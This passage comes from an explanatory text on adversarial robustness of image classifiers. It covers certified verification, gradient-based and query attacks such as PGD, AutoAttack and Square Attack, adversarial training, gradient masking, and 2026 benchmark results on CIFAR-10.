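where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal number is below t. As in the Gaussian limits on every classifier, the worst possibility is a boundary that is a flat plane. The share stays above one half, so the answer stays "cat", for every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this guaranteed distance is 0.64.

The engineer has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If the network labels all of 1,000 copies "cat", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a distance of 1.23. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the distance rises only to about 1.9. The method works for networks of any size, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong. The smoothed classifier may also be less accurate, since noise hides detail. The smallest perturbation that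 changes its answer can be much larger than the guaranteed distance, because the guarantee has to hold for even the most fragile network consistent with p.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 main problems, each of which combined a network, a set of inputs and a property to prove or refute. α,β-CROWN won by solving 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with 92%.

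The table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved in six of the test sets. TinyImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
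| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably fixes most ReLUs as active or inactive. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer and ResNet test sets exclude images that a basic bounding method could certify, so the solve rates for all images would be higher.

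Verifiers can have bugs too. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. But the test set's designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so it would probably not expose false proofs. On other test sets, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers. Another test set contains hidden counterexamples that standard gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 there, while a simple tool that combines such an attack with a bounding step found none.

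Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, while the networks themselves run in finite precision. A network's answer to an input very close to a decision boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs it. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a small numerical tolerance no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

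The competition report also gives certified accuracies for six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column shows the share of images it could not decide within that limit.

| Data and budget per pixel | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
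| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, the solver determines these networks' robust accuracy with little uncertainty, but training them to be certifiable has made them much less accurate on unperturbed images. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have reached about 71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, twice the certified figure, though 71% is only an upper limit on their true robust accuracy.

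At 2/255, the best verifier available can't determine whether the standard or the wide network is more robust, even with both sets of weights and more than 15 minutes per image. It certifies a robust accuracy of 66.0% for the standard network and 60.3% for the wide one, but because it leaves some images unsettled, the true figures could be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, respectively.

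## Gradient-based attacks and other cheap substitutes

An exact solver can spend more than 15 minutes on one image without reaching an answer, so people who test ordinary networks look for damaging perturbations with methods that take seconds. Most of these methods use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes with each input number. Computing it takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the input, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the pixels. Researchers usually measure an attack's computation by the number of passes.

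### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as if it were linear around the input. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

For a linear model, this is the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only close to x, but a single step with a budget of 0.25 made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

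Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The version that Mądry and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the perturbation set.
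5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

With Π for the projection, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)))

Under an ℓ∞ limit, projection clips each pixel's change to at most ε in either direction. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03, and earlier steps have brought the pixel to 0.525. Another step of 0.01 would take it to 0.535, so clipping brings it back to 0.53. Under an ℓ2 limit, projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that, and keeps its direction. In both cases the attack also keeps every pixel within the valid range.

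The step size has to suit the number of steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01. Forty such steps can move a pixel from its original value to either end of its allowed range, but not from one end to the other, a distance of 0.6. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained digit network under attacks that use increasing amounts of computation.

| Attack | Passes per image | Accuracy |
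|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% |

Two thousand times as many passes broke another 6.3% of the digits.

PGD runs from different starting points tend to reach similar losses, but Mądry and colleagues found that their end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. PGD therefore gives a fairly repeatable estimate of the damage, but the perturbation it finds depends on the starting point, even for a single trained network.

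### A gradient that points away from the worst case

Suppose an attacker can change one number by δ, anywhere between −1 and 1, and the model's margin is

1 − 0.2δ − 3·max(0, −δ − 0.5)

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means an error. At δ = 0 the last term is zero and the slope is −0.2, so an attacker can lower the margin by increasing δ. FGSM with a budget of 1 moves to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.8. PGD started from zero also ends there, however many steps it takes, because the slope is constant between 0 and 1.

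To the left, the margin rises to 1.1 at δ = −0.5. Then it falls steeply, crossing zero at about −0.89 and reaching −0.3 at δ = −1, the true worst case. The gradient at the starting point leads directly away from this worst case.

Random starts help PGD find the worst case. With small steps, PGD reaches −1 whenever it starts to the left of −0.5, which a uniformly random start does with probability 0.25. At least one of ten starts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 0.94. A random guess without gradient steps would land on an error only about 5% of the time. In an image with thousands of numbers, though, a far smaller share of starts may lead to the worst case. If the share is one in a million, the probability that at least one of 20 starts succeeds is about 0.002%.

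Restarts also use up passes. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, each with at most 2,000 passes per image. They scored each one by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any implementation found, with 100% for a match. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes, one attack scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a software library. The library made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes the attack needed to try smaller budgets.

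### Searching for the smallest successful perturbation

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, choose a wrong class t and use gradient descent to minimise

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, highest score among the other classes − score of t)

The second term disappears once the model outputs t. The constant c sets the weight of the error relative to the size of the perturbation. Suppose the bracketed difference is 1 − 2δ for a scalar δ, so that the smallest successful change is 0.5. For c below 0.5, the minimum lies at δ = c, which is too small to succeed. For any larger c, it lies at exactly 0.5, but if c is very large, the error term dominates the first steps of gradient descent and the distance has almost no effect. Carlini and Wagner therefore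 look for the smallest c that works. When they compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 400,000 forward and backward passes per image. The choice of loss changed the quality of the results by up to a factor of three, and cross-entropy did worst.

DeepFool is an older method that needs much less computation. It treats the network as linear, computes the smallest perturbation that would succeed on that linear model, moves there and repeats until the network's answer changes. In the one-number example, the margin is 1 and the slope is −0.2 at the start, so DeepFool predicts an error at δ = 5. If the input can move that far, the method stops there, although a change of 0.89 to the left would also cause an error.

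One run of a minimum-distance attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 for four correctly classified images. Robust accuracy is then at most 75% for a budget of 0.2 and at most 25% for a budget of 0.5. A tester can get the same information by rerunning a fixed-budget attack with different budgets, and Cinà and colleagues found that some fixed-budget attacks do about as well this way as attacks that minimise distance directly.

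### AutoAttack

A tester who runs PGD has to choose a loss, a step size and a number of steps, and poor choices make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

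- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy.
- APGD with a different loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients.

APGD replaces the fixed step size with one that shrinks during the attack, so that it explores widely at first and then refines the best result. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks its progress at set points (for a 100-step run, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99). It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point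 so far.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy gives almost no gradient when a model is very confident. Take scores of 12 for the correct class and 9 and 4 for the next two. The cross-entropy is about 0.05. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but in ordinary computer arithmetic the cross-entropy and its gradient become exactly zero, and the attack cannot move. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

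−(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

It equals −3/8 for these scores both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that replaces the highest other score with the score of a chosen wrong class and changes the denominator slightly. Targeting wrong classes one at a time found adversarial perturbations for more images than the untargeted version did on nearly all the CIFAR and ImageNet networks tested.

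FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), follows the gradients of the class scores and minimises distance, so it still works on some models where the loss gradient is uninformative. Square Attack covers cases where no gradient is useful. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two APGD attacks left about 40% and 32% accuracy, and Square Attack left about 20%. Together the attacks left 18.5%, because they succeeded on different images.

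The "Auto" in AutoAttack refers only to the settings. The user still picks the perturbation set and the budget, and the attacks don't adapt to the design of a particular defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

Models that behave randomly need a separate version of the attack suite. It averages 20 gradients for every APGD step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes. This version omits FAB, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the attack fail. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used this version on a network with random internal starting states. They also ran PGD with five restarts and between 10 and 100 steps, ran the ordinary Square Attack, and tested perturbations computed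 on another network.

The standard version of AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on an image that withstands it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted up to 7,566 passes in practice. They built combinations that needed fewer passes from a pool of minimum-distance attacks, repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per pass. Under ℓ2 limits, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks.

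### Queries and surrogates

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that needs only the scores a model returns. The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly raised or lowered by ε. In each round, it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, randomly moves all the values in the square to either their upper or lower limits. It keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink over time, much as the steps do in APGD, and the attack stops once the model misclassifies the image.

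In the one-number example, this attack starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each later round proposes one of the two at random. After ten queries, the chance that it has missed the worst case is 1 in 1,024, while PGD started from zero never finds it. The search works well here because the worst case lies at a limit and one number has only two limits. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 2^3072 combinations of limits, and 5,000 queries cover almost none of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares partly because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them.

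Some attackers see only the model's final answer, not its scores, and must find by trial which changes to the input alter that answer. Others craft the perturbation on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target. This takes as little as one query per image, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that training the surrogate can itself take a lot of computation, particularly for ImageNet. The attack is also somewhat weaker after transfer. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy left 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when they attacked the network directly.

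The table compares what the methods need. The passes are per image, for an image that resists to the end.

| Method | What it needs | Passes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | 2 | One candidate perturbation |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | Gradients | 4,000 | The most damaging candidate found |
| Carlini and Wagner's search | Gradients | 400,000 | A short successful perturbation |
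| AutoAttack | Gradients and scores | Up to about 7,600 | Success or failure within a budget |
| Square Attack, as in AutoAttack | Scores | 5,000 | Success or failure within a budget |
| Surrogate attack | Similar data and a trained surrogate | 1 on the target | A candidate made for another model |
| Gradient-alignment score | Gradients on a few public images | 3 | A score for ranking models |

### A score without an attack

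The last row of the table is a method that never perturbs an image. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, hypothesize that a robust model's sensitivity follows the visible structure of an image, while a fragile model's is scattered. Their score, Structural Gradient Alignment, uses the model's own prediction for an image as the label and computes the gradient of the loss once. It keeps only the signs of the gradient, sometimes after dropping the smallest entries, and turns them into a greyscale map. It then extracts edges from both the map and the image and measures how much they overlap. One overlap measure gives 2 × 450/1,800, or 0.5, if the image has 1,000 edge pixels, the map has 800 and they share 450. The final score is an average over about ten images, which need no labels and can come from an unrelated collection.

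The researchers compared pairs of models from a set of 38, which included ordinary classifiers and systems that answer questions about images. Using ten images, the score ranked 83.7% of the pairs in the same order as attack-based tests did, where guessing would get 50%. With one image, it matched on 78.3%. FGSM on the same ten images did no better than guessing.

Ranking 14 classifiers with the score took 18.2 seconds, whereas running AutoAttack on one model took 5.4 hours. The comparison is uneven because AutoAttack ran on 1,000 images and the score used ten per model. It is fairer to compare passes per image, of which the score needs three and AutoAttack several thousand.

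An agreement of 84% leaves about 15 of the 91 pairs among 14 models in the wrong order, and agreement was only 73% for the five image-question systems. The score also has 4,608 possible settings. Choosing the best ones would have raised agreement to 97.8%, but doing so requires the correct ranking, which would make the score unnecessary. The reference rankings come from PGD and AutoAttack, so a model whose robustness is overestimated under both attacks would also count as robust in the comparison. The score can help testers decide which models to test properly first. It gives neither a perturbation nor a limit on the error rate, and nobody has yet proved a general connection between this kind of alignment and robustness.

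### Reading the result of an attack

A successful attack proves that the model fails on an input, but an unsuccessful attack may have missed a perturbation that works, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In the one-number example, all ten random starts miss the worst case about 6% of the time, and the tester then records a fragile input as robust.

Because an attack can only overestimate a model's robustness, adding a weak one to a test does no harm and takes only extra time. Comparing models is riskier. If an attack leaves model A with 60% accuracy and model B with 55%, the tester has proved that A can be made to misclassify at least 40% of the test images and B at least 45%. A may be more robust, or its loss may be harder for that attack to increase.

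*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced AutoAttack that omits FAB, runs 40 steps instead of 100, and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Omitting an attack can only raise the measured accuracy, and running fewer steps will usually raise it too. Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 can move the measured accuracy about one percentage point in either direction.

### Adversarial training

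Adversarial training uses the same approximate attacks to build a more robust model. The ideal goal is to choose weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

Computing the inner maximum exactly at every training step is infeasible, so the procedure runs a short attack against the current weights, replaces each image with its perturbed version, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. It repeats the attack on the next batch because the update changes which perturbations raise the loss.

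The update treats δ as fixed, although δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, where the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at the input where the maximum occurs. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply, since ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

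The approximation can still fail. In the one-number example, an attack that starts from zero returns δ = 1, where the model is already right, so training on that point may leave the error at δ = −1 uncorrected.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on ordinary and FGSM-perturbed images, weighted equally in the loss. This reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations were allowed, FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD, a stronger attack.

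Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies how this failure begins. With a budget of 16/255, robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed in the ninth pass through the training data. As robustness collapses, the single-step attack fails to mislead the model on a growing number of training images. Training on those images distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. A penalty that suppresses them can prevent the collapse.

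Multi-step attacks are more reliable but take more computation. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per update, so each update took eight forward and eight backward passes instead of one of each. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) puts one adversarial training step at 27 times the computation of a forward pass. That is about nine times an ordinary training step, if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one. According to Habibi and colleagues, the largest CIFAR-10 runs now use hundreds of millions of synthetic images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Researchers are still working on methods that need less computation, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) scores them on training time, memory, and accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack.

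Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking, as the edited training images did, and a PGD test will then miss the damaging perturbations that remain. Square Attack searches differently from the attacks used in training, so it is a useful check on networks trained with PGD.

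## How closely attacks approach the true worst case

On networks small enough for an exact solver, researchers can measure how far attacks fall short of the true worst case. On larger networks the evidence is indirect, and it includes many defences that looked strong until someone attacked them a different way.

### Seven attacks against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi made the largest direct comparison. They ran seven heuristic methods under an ℓ∞ limit on the same digits, photographs and small networks as their exact solver, then compared the length of the shortest successful perturbation that any method found with the solver's exact minimum. The seven methods were PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's search, two other gradient-based attacks and random noise. The only similar test they knew of had covered 90 digits and one network.

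With the slower settings, the shortest perturbation found by the seven attacks was on average 4.09% longer than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10. The extra computation made almost no difference, since the figures with faster settings were 4.65% and 2.04%, and all the attacks together then took about eight hours on a desktop computer. For about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the slower settings exceeded the minimum by no more than 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can represent.

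Errors of this size hardly affect measured robust accuracy. If an attack overestimates every distance by 2%, testing with a budget of 8/255 gives the same result as an exact test at 7.84/255. Only images whose smallest successful perturbation falls between those two values wrongly count as robust.

The errors were also very regular from image to image, which an average alone cannot show. A straight line fitted to the attacks' distances accounted for about 99% of the variation in the exact distances (the average R² was 0.99 or higher in every group of tests), so a tester could correct most of the overestimate. Fewer attacks would have done nearly as well in most of the tests. A pool of three gave an R² of about 0.99 in three of the four groups and 0.94 in the other, and dropping FGSM and random noise from the full pool made no noticeable difference.

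The networks were tiny, though, with at most about 80,000 parameters. The VGG16 network in the 2026 verification competition is more than 1,700 times as large as the largest. Even without an attack, the best CIFAR-10 network classified only 56% of the photographs correctly. The comparison also leaves out the images for which the solver found no optimum, and attacks may do worse on those. All the networks had ordinary or adversarial training, and none contained a component that disrupts gradients.

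The result also concerns only the length of the perturbation. Networks often have several successful perturbations of nearly equal length in very different directions, so an attack can come within 2% of the minimum length and still find a perturbation far from the smallest one.

### How gradients become misleading

Gradient masking is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose a classifier outputs "plus" when its input is above zero, and a defence first rounds the input to the nearest tenth. An input of 0.32 becomes 0.3. Very small changes to the input don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack never moves, however many steps it takes. But subtracting 0.4 from the input gives −0.08, which rounds to −0.1, and the output becomes "minus". The defence has moved the decision boundary by only 0.05 while removing the gradient that the attack uses.

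A tester who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the model didn't round. The slope is then 1, and one step finds the damaging change. Researchers call this substitution backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The model still rounds when it classifies the altered input, so a successful attack works against the actual model.

Training can cause gradient masking without any such component. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied two networks trained partly on FGSM examples, one for MNIST digits and one for ImageNet photographs. The table gives their error rates on perturbations from different sources.

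| How the attacker computed the perturbation | MNIST error | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the network itself | 3.6% | 26.8% |
| One step on an undefended network, same architecture | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| One step on an undefended network, different architecture | 18.2% | 36.5% |
| A random step, then one gradient step on the network itself | 34.1% | 64.3% |

The perturbations transferred from other networks did more damage than the one-step attack on the network itself, so the one-step attack did not find the worst case. An attacker who has the weights can use any perturbation that an attacker without them can use, so the true worst case does at least as much damage as any transferred perturbation.

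Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the shape of the loss near each image. The loss rises sharply at first in the direction of the network's gradient and then hardly changes, so a full-sized step in that direction does little harm. On MNIST, a random change of 0.05 per pixel was enough to move the image out of the sharply curved region. The gradient at the new point led to much more damaging perturbations, even though only 0.25 per pixel of the budget remained.

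One-step training can produce this shape because the loss on its own FGSM examples can fall in two ways. The network can learn to withstand strong perturbations, or its gradient can change so that FGSM produces weak ones. The results suggest that the second happened at least in part. FGSM examples from the hardened MNIST network fooled an undefended network 24.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for examples from an undefended network with a different architecture. When the researchers replaced each digit with the signs of the gradient, the hardened network still gave the right label 43% of the time.

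### Rounding errors in the loss

When a model is very confident, rounding can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but the gradient becomes unreliable well before that. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. With two classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 once the correct class's score leads by about 17, so this slope becomes zero. The slope with respect to the other class's score is tiny but stays above zero until the lead reaches roughly 100. Between these two leads, the attack uses only the gradient of the wrong class's score and ignores the gradient of the correct class's score.

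Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, correct this by rescaling the scores before computing the loss. If the top score leads by Δ, multiplying all the scores by t/Δ changes the lead to t. The rounding error matters least when the useful part of the gradient is largest, and the size of that part is proportional to

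(t/Δ)(1 − p)

With two classes, 1 − p equals 1/(1 + eᵗ), and the expression is largest at t ≈ 1.28. An earlier version of the method fixed t at 1, where the expression is only about 3% below its maximum. This may be why recomputing the best t at every step lowered measured accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on each CIFAR-10 defence tested at 8/255.

Rescaling itself made a bigger difference. On 13 of the 15 defences, a 100-step attack on plain cross-entropy left 1.2 to 3.4 points more accuracy than AutoAttack did. With the rescaled loss, 100 steps came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15, although AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 steps. On one of those 14, the plain attack left 79.1% accuracy, the rescaled attack 40.1% and AutoAttack 39.8%, so a tester who ran only the plain attack would have thought the network about twice as robust as it was.

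The exception was a network trained with a method called MMA. Rescaling lowered its measured accuracy only from 47.7% to 47.1%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.8%. Yu and colleagues treat floating-point error as the root cause of overestimated robustness, but something else must account for most of the gap on this network.

### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any recorded attack. The second figure sometimes comes from an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the particular defence. In three CIFAR-10 entries, the defence is a component added to an existing robust network, so the gain from it is easy to check.

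| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the strongest recorded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but each modified network did worse than the original under the stronger attack. The attack on the neural ODE block also used perturbations computed on the original network, which still worked after the block was added. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so the slope there is zero, as in the rounding example. Running AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks with BPDA restored the missing slope.

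The drop was larger for a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. AutoAttack left the network with 18.5% accuracy. An extra restart of a gradient-based attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.4%. An adaptive attack reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16%. Four other published defences on the leaderboard retain between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under attack, hardly more than an undefended network.

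The pattern goes back to the early years of the field. Marro and Lombardi list broken defences, including defensive distillation, several detectors of adversarial examples and ensembles of weak defences. MagNet, for example, relied on a model of what genuine images look like. Carlini and Wagner broke it by searching for images that the classifier got wrong and MagNet accepted as genuine. Later attacks also broke more elaborate, adaptive defences.

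However, the failures are concentrated in defences with unusual components. For 93 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, the lowest recorded accuracy is within 0.13 points of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. Many of these are plain adversarially trained networks, on which AutoAttack seems to work well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two figures are identical for most entries, which may only mean that nobody has recorded a stronger attack.

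### Checks that expose a poor evaluation

True robust accuracy satisfies a few simple rules. If measured robust accuracy breaks one of them, a tester can tell that the attack has missed damaging perturbations, even without knowing the worst case.

Robust accuracy cannot rise when the budget grows, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. It must also fall to chance or below once the budget is large enough. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. If an attack with this budget leaves accuracy at 30%, it has missed a successful perturbation for at least 20% of the images.

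If an attack comes close to the worst case, adding steps and random restarts should change the result very little. The 40-step attack on the digit network of Mądry and colleagues fails this check, because longer attacks with more restarts made the network misclassify more digits. A stable result is reassuring but doesn't prove that the attack is close to the worst case, since in the rounding example a million steps do no more than one.

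An attack with more information should do at least as well as one with less. If random noise, a gradient-free search or a transferred perturbation breaks images that a gradient-based attack couldn't, the gradients were probably misleading. Square Attack, a gradient-free search, exposed this problem in one defended CIFAR-10 network. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues advised researchers to test every new defence with transferred examples, and the neural ODE result shows that this advice still applies after a full run of AutoAttack.

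Defences can pass all these checks and still fail against an adaptive attack. To design one, a tester finds which part of the defence blocks the search, then removes it from the gradient computation, attacks the model without it, or averages over it if it is random. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a 2026 defence that needs such an attack. It classifies an image by its distance to class averages, which depend partly on the network's predictions for the current batch. Choosing the top prediction is an abrupt step, so small changes can make the output jump. The paper warns that standard gradient-based attacks would give a false sense of security, and instead computes perturbations on several substitute models, including the original classifier. This still misses any perturbation that fools the defence but none of the substitutes.

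Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and the tester can never be sure of having tried enough. RobustBench describes adaptive evaluation as valuable but too slow and impossible to standardise, so it relies on AutoAttack and restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Part of the checking can be automated. A tool described in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

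### What the path of an attack reveals

Testers can also record details of each step of an attack, such as how fast the loss rises and whether the gradient keeps its direction. Durgule (2026) did this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. One version was adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 per pixel and another with 0.2.

Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.2, the first version kept 8.35% accuracy and the second kept 68.24%. Yet their average loss curves looked similar, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't reliably show how robust a model is, whereas the number of steps before the model makes an error clearly separates the two versions.

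However, the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two versions are about equally robust (73.0% and 75.3% accuracy), so one would expect similar curves. The experiment shows that an attack's path at one budget can be a poor guide to robustness at a larger one, which is a good reason to test several budgets. It doesn't show that two models with very different robustness at the same budget can have similar loss curves.

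At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the version trained with the smaller budget and 0.20 for the version trained with the larger one. The second version withstood large perturbations much better despite its less stable gradients, so stable gradients are not a sign of robustness. A loss curve that levels off doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst case, because the search may have settled on a lower maximum. All these measurements come from one small architecture and one dataset.

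### Measured robustness on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The most widely used benchmark is CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71%, counting the strongest recorded attack on each model. The model with this score is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 that was trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images and correctly classifies 93.68% of unperturbed test images. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 defended models on this leaderboard and found none newer than 2024.

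Bunzel names a different network, the larger of the two with MeanSparse, as the most robust because the survey ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 75.28% for this network. A stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so it should rank second.

Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. The 2018 method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best figure had reached 65.87% by October 2020, and it rose by about 8 points over the next four years. A better attack could still lower any of these figures.

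Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. The 98 defended models average 87.5%, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5%. Part of that difference comes from architecture. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 points relative to undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

### Between the attack and the certificate

If an attack and a verifier use the same perturbation set, the attack gives an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy and the verifier gives a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for seven-layer convolutional networks, using AutoAttack as the attack and α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Certified training includes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss in the training loss, which makes the trained network easier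 to verify.

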